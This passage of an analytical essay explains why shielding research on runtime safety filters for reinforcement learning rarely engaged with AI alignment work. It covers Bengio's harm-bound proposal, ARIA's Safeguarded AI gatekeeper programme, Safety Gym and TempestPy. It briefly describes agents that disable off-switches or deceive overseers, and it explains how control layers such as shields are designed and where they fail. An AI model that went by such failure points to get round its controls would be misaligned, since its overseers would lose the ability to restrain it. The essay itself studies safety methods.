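Bengio, who is also among the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a way to manage without one settled world model. As Dalrymple and colleagues outline it, a neural network learns a probability distribution over many possible theories of the world, given the data so far. The system then estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and rejects it if the bound is too high. In its simplest form, the estimate for action a and data D is

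P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T),

where the sum runs over the theories T.

Suppose the drone's data leave a 95% chance that a cell is empty and a 5% chance that it contains a crane. Flying through the cell carries a 0.1% risk of a crash if it is empty, and a crash is certain if it contains a crane. The estimated risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%, so with a limit of 1%, the system rejects the action. A shield computed only from the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

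With more data, the system can be less cautious. If a camera that misses one crane in ten reports no crane, the probability of a crane falls to about 0.5% and the estimated risk to 0.6%, so the drone may fly. A more cautious system would use the most dangerous theory that is still plausible instead of the average, much as the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the worst probabilities in a set.

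Unlike the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues, which need a list of possible transitions, the proposal uses a distribution over theories that can also represent uncertainty about the list itself.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. A theory that the network leaves out adds nothing to the sum, even if it is true. Kosoy's theorem about an agent with an advisor has the same gap, since it assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. Exact calculation over all theories is usually infeasible, and the neural network only approximates it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the right answer as the network grows and trains for longer, but this does not limit the error at any given time. By their ranking, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher, which can measure after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. Convergence in the limit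 alone is level 6 or 7.

As with shielding, someone must still define harm, and limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk.

### What became of the gatekeeper

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", which is roughly a large-scale shield.

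ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency has since cancelled a competition to fund a team that would have trained specialised AI systems for the programme, and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's software tools. The cancellation came shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills, so ARIA would more likely than not have chosen nobody.

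The second change affects the gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a workflow has become less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, has shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA, a leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

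This moves the programme away from shielding. A shield restrains an unverified agent, while a verified firewall protects a system from attacks, including those by AI. The new tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software, hardware designs and scientific models, along with proofs that people or other programs can check. The listed applications still include control of physical systems and run-time monitoring, which would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and flag anomalies.

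Alignment researchers will recognise some of the programme's open questions. One specification Ammann gives as an example sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This specification uses the inaction baseline from research on side effects and shares one of its weaknesses, because it does not count damage that inaction would also have caused.

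Ammann also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit them, and another studies how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. It reviews proposals in quarterly batches, expects to fund only a few and may fund none in a given round, according to the call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The revised thesis still put the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI", but ARIA's *Funded projects* page now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

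## Why was there so little exchange?

Alignment researchers have given reasons for doubting hand-written safeguards and formal verification, but in doing so they rarely mention shields. Shielding researchers seldom wrote about alignment at all. The account below of both groups' motives is therefore mostly inferred from what they wrote, tested and left out.

### Hazards that nobody can list

Amodei and colleagues doubted in 2016 that designers could hard-code a safeguard against every failure, and Saunders and colleagues repeated the point a year later. Both groups wanted a method that would carry over from one task to the next. Amodei and colleagues thought a more principled method would help even with a robot helicopter, where a hand-coded rule works, because engineers would have less to write for each new domain. They proposed a set of test environments with very different dangers, all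 of which a single design would have to avoid. Saunders and colleagues chose not to define "catastrophe" formally and let the overseer decide what to block. A shield that needs a new specification and a new model for every environment does not fit either plan well.

However, the objection combines a list of harms with a list of the situations that lead to them, and a synthesis program computes the second list from the first. Saunders and colleagues describe the catastrophes in *Road Runner* as more diverse and complex than those in *Pong*, and their Blocker missed one in an unfamiliar corner of the screen. But the harm itself fits into one short formula, G ¬(level 1 ∧ life lost). Only the ways of losing a life were diverse, and a backward computation would have found them. To run it, someone would have needed a model of how the Coyote moves and a program that reports where both characters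 are.

The cleaning robot is harder to shield because nobody can list every object in an office that it must not damage, and synthesis does not help with harms missing from the specification.

*Safety Gym* weakens this explanation. Ray and colleagues had to list hazards too. Their environments contain five kinds: danger zones on the floor, vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each kind can have its own cost. The vase, which Amodei and colleagues had used to illustrate a harm that designers overlook, thus became a labelled object with a cost attached. (In the easier version of one task, there is a vase in the room and the agent pays nothing for hitting it.)

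Worry about unlisted hazards is a well-supported reason for alignment researchers' work on impact measures, but a weak reason for ignoring shields in safe exploration. Constrained reinforcement learning needs a stated cost function just as a shield needs a stated specification, so this worry cannot explain why they chose constrained reinforcement learning over shields.

### Doubts about verifying neural networks

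Amodei and colleagues briefly reviewed other communities that work on safety. They called the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful", but said such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

A shield does not require anyone to verify a neural network. The 2017 proof holds for any sequence of choices the agent might make, so the network can be as large and as opaque as its designers like. The aircraft example is similar in this respect. A collision avoidance system tells pilots how to steer clear of one another, and engineers can prove things about its advice without a theory of how pilots think. (A pilot can ignore the advice, whereas an agent behind a shield cannot.)

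*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect that methods for software will not carry over to machine learning. A trained network has no separate modules that an engineer can check one at a time, and a short patch cannot make it free of errors.

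All of this is true of the network, but a shield is ordinary software. The objection applies again when a network supplies the shield's labels, for example when a vision model has to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image or a language model has to decide whether a trip is urgent.

Other researchers concerned with the long-term safety of AI had made verification a priority. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided research on robust AI into four areas:

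- **Verification:** proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

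They listed verification as both a short-term and a long-term priority. As a sign of progress, they cited seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had mathematically checked against a formal specification. They also hoped that engineers could prove guarantees for the components of an AI system and combine them into a guarantee for the whole. A shield is such a component, although the article appeared before anyone had applied one to reinforcement learning.

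Russell and colleagues concluded that much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. Robots work in environments that their designers only partly know, and the statistical guarantees available for learning agents required impractically large amounts of data.

The article was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, and Amodei and colleagues cite both. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter on its website, also funded *Trial without Error*. Alignment researchers could therefore easily have known that verification was on the agenda.

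The doubt was real, but there is little evidence that it kept anyone away from shields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions it in half a sentence. The same paper does not dismiss formal ideas as such, since it recommends looking at reachability analysis, which checks whether a known cautious policy can always bring the system back to a safe region, and at model repair, which alters a trained model until it has a desired safety property. Perhaps some researchers associated formal methods with proofs about networks and so never opened a paper on shields, but this is a guess.

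### Proving a requirement and choosing one

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The 2017 shields of Alshiekh and colleagues fit this form exactly. They compute a shield from a game that the agent wins if the specification still holds or if the environment has departed from its model. This winning condition is "φ implies ψ" written as a set of safe states.

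A system with such a proof can still go wrong if φ is false, as with the crane missing from the drone's map, or if ψ is not what people want. Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

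Shielding researchers mostly prove that φ implies ψ. Alignment researchers have spent more of their effort on where ψ comes from, and on what a capable agent does if ψ is wrong or if someone tries to correct it. Ray and colleagues report that this difference affected how people received their own proposal to use constraints. Critics objected that constraints only move the alignment problem elsewhere, since a designer can get a constraint wrong as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues add that much of the field was trying to learn objectives from human data instead, and "by and large" wanted to eliminate hand-written safety specifications. The same objection applies to shields, so critics would probably have raised it against them too.

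Ray and colleagues replied that the two approaches are compatible, because a program can learn a cost function from human data just as it can learn a reward function. They also conjectured that a separate list of prohibitions would be easier to learn and to reuse. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments did not test this conjecture, since all the costs in *Safety Gym* are hand-written. If it is right, it also favours shields, because their specifications are separate from the reward.

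Some alignment research did use logic, but on other problems. Russell and colleagues discuss verifying systems that modify themselves, perhaps repeatedly. Such a system would have to establish the reliability of a successor that reasons much as it does. This is difficult because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. Shielding work on systems such as a water tank would be of little use to a researcher studying this problem.

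The explanation that the two fields asked different questions has the most direct support, because researchers in both describe their aims that way. But it does not explain the lack of exchange on safe exploration, where both fields were asking the same question. Ray and colleagues divide a "central question for the field" into how to formulate safety specifications for reinforcement learning and how to ensure that an agent satisfies them throughout exploration. Shielding researchers had been working on the second part since 2017.

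### Benchmarks that did not suit shields

In 2019 OpenAI announced that researchers on safe exploration had not yet agreed on a formalism, and it proposed constrained reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues argued that a fixed penalty for danger is hard to choose and does not ensure safety during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy. They also argued that constraints match how safety engineers work, which is to name hazards and keep the system away from them.

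The algorithms that did best in their tests use an adjustable penalty. They maximise

J_r − λ · (J_c − d),

where J_r is the expected reward per episode, J_c is the expected cost and d is the limit on cost. The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. OpenAI compares this to raising the fine for collisions until a self-driving car has no more of them than the operator accepts.

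The experiments allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could stay within the limit throughout a training run of 10 million steps and still have 250,000 unsafe steps. Averaged over all 18 environments, the two algorithms of this type earned 24% and 33% as much reward as a standard unconstrained algorithm and had about a quarter as many unsafe steps. They learned almost nothing useful with the four-legged robot.

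Ray and colleagues recognised that standard algorithms without a model or a memory of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", so they considered methods with a model especially promising. A shield is one such method. The researchers reviewed many definitions of safety and many techniques, including human overrides and learned corrections to unsafe actions, and argued against several alternatives to constraints, but they did not discuss shields.

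The benchmark would have been a difficult place to try one. Its robots move continuously and the layout changes at random in every episode, so engineers could not compute a single shield in advance for a fixed map. The environments that shielding researchers now offer are very different:

| | *Safety Gym* (2019) | *MiniGridSafe* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| World | Simulated physics | Grid of cells |
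| Actions | Continuous motor commands | Moves from cell to cell |
| Model for computing a shield | None supplied | Generated automatically |
| Hazards | Danger zones, vases, pillars, wrong buttons, gremlins | Lava, slippery tiles, other moving agents |
| Usual safety requirement | A limit on average cost | A limit on the risk of reaching a bad state |

*GUARD* (2023), another benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, builds on *Safety Gym*, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adopts *Safety Gym*'s proposal to count cost over the whole training run, not only for the final policy. It seems fairly safe to infer that a researcher who entered the subject through these benchmarks would have encountered constraints first and might never have encountered a shield. The mismatch could be overcome, since Oh and colleagues later tested safety filters on the successor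 to *Safety Gym*.

### Tools that few people could use

Pranger and Könighofer, who work on shielding, write that the theory is well developed but that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom applied it, mainly because no convenient software connected the two fields. To their knowledge, the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments is Tempest, which they and others published in 2021. Users ran it from a command line, while most reinforcement learning research uses Python. They had to describe the environment in PRISM, a modelling language that few of them knew, then extract the shield from a table in the program's output and write their own code to connect it to the agent.

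Their new library, TempestPy, automates most of this. For an environment in *MiniGridSafe*, the grid world they released with it, a user goes through three steps in an ordinary Python script:

1. One command translates the environment into a PRISM model. If there are other agents that might be hostile, the model is a game; otherwise it is an MDP.
2. The user states a safety property and a risk threshold, and the program computes the risk of every action in every state. The property `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, for example, asks for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. This happens once, before training.
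3. A "wrapper" places the shield around the environment. It can act as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

The wrapper uses Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and their environments, so existing training code needs few changes.

In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding in the direction the tile slopes. Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded agent ended with a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

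Outside *MiniGridSafe*, users still have to write the PRISM model and a function that converts the agent's observations into states of that model. The program also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add more compact methods and automatic translation for other libraries, including one for robotics. For now, alignment researchers would still have to do the harder half of the work in most environments where they might want a shield.

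A lack of software is a convincing explanation for why so few people used shields. The researchers who give this explanation had built the earlier tool and knew its drawbacks, although they also had a new one to recommend. The explanation is less convincing for why so few people cited shields, because researchers can discuss a method without running it, as Ray and colleagues did with many methods.

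### The move to language models

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. Three years later, Ray and colleagues wanted it to be a critical focus of reinforcement learning research. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues organised their agenda around robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety" (the safety of the setting in which people use AI), with no heading for safe exploration. They gave recent large-scale models as one reason for a new list.

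Safe exploration is reduced to a single sentence under "unintended consequences", a suggestion to teach systems to abide by constraints and act cautiously. The sentence cites *Safety Gym* and *Trial without Error* but nothing on shields. Side effects get a few sentences, on agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone whatever they do not understand. Hendrycks and colleagues rated unintended consequences as highly neglected but gave the topic their lowest score for tractability, meaning that they did not expect a large research effort to achieve much at the time.

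Two publications from 2024 are consistent with this change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* compares the 2016 and 2021 lists and finds that the later one covers a wider range of problems, including monitoring and systemic effects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* gives formal methods a role, but in the software surrounding AI systems, where they could help ensure that the systems run in secure environments and consist of trustworthy code. *Containment Verification* later took a similar approach for language-model agents.

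Language models could plausibly make safe exploration seem less pressing. A robot arm that flails about while it learns can injure the person beside it, but harmful text that a model writes during training hurts no one if only a grading program reads it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument. They say they focused on problems that remained unsolved and added new ones arising from recent progress.

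Research on safe exploration continued under the name of safe reinforcement learning, as *GUARD* and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* show. But it became more a neighbouring specialty than a central part of alignment research.

The move to language models can help explain why the fields stayed apart after 2019, but not why they were apart to begin with. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) and *Safety Gym* (2019) were both about reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds, where shields would have been most relevant, yet neither discussed formal shields. A single agenda from 2021 is also weak evidence of what a whole field was doing.

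### What kept alignment questions out of shielding

Shielding researchers also neglected alignment research, and their reasons are even less documented. Where researchers publish may have played a part. Of the 23 references in Pranger and Könighofer's paper, four are from the Computer Aided Verification conference, and at least five more are from other conferences and journals on verification and software tools. None is from alignment research. But six are from AI conferences and journals, including large ones that alignment researchers also read, so separate venues can be only part of the explanation.

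The choice of problem seems more important. Pranger and Könighofer name two barriers to the use of shields, the lack of tools and the difficulty of modelling the environment, but they don't include the difficulty of deciding what to forbid. In their demonstrations, that takes one line, such as "the agent is in the lava". Amodei and colleagues had doubted that anyone could completely specify what to forbid for a robot in an office. If a field's main results are proofs that start from a specification, most of its papers will not address whether the specification is right. Nobody in the field says so outright, and there are exceptions, such as Georgescu and colleagues' work on repairing specifications.

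The form of the guarantee may also have discouraged shielding researchers from asking about agents' motives. An absolute shield works for every agent, whether it is incompetent, highly capable or hostile, so its designers do not need to know what the agent wants. Alignment researchers study motives because they worry about agents that disable the off-switch or deceive their overseers. Shielding researchers treat such an agent as another source of actions to filter. They assume in their proofs that the agent cannot influence the shield, so the proofs give them no reason to study agents that try to do so.

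The test environments leave out the same questions. *MiniGridSafe* generates the shield's model directly from the environment, and Pranger and Könighofer rightly present this as an advantage, because the model always matches the environment. But experiments there will not show what happens when the model is wrong, unless someone introduces an error on purpose. Every hazard also has a label, so none can be missing from the specification.

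*AI Safety Gridworlds*, the alignment benchmark from 2017, looks much like the gridworlds used in shielding experiments. But as Ray and colleagues explain, its designers gave each environment two scores, a reward that the agent can see and a hidden measure of whether it is doing the task safely. Alignment researchers wanted to study the gap between the two. In a standard shielding experiment, the researchers write the safety requirement into the shield, so there is no gap to measure.
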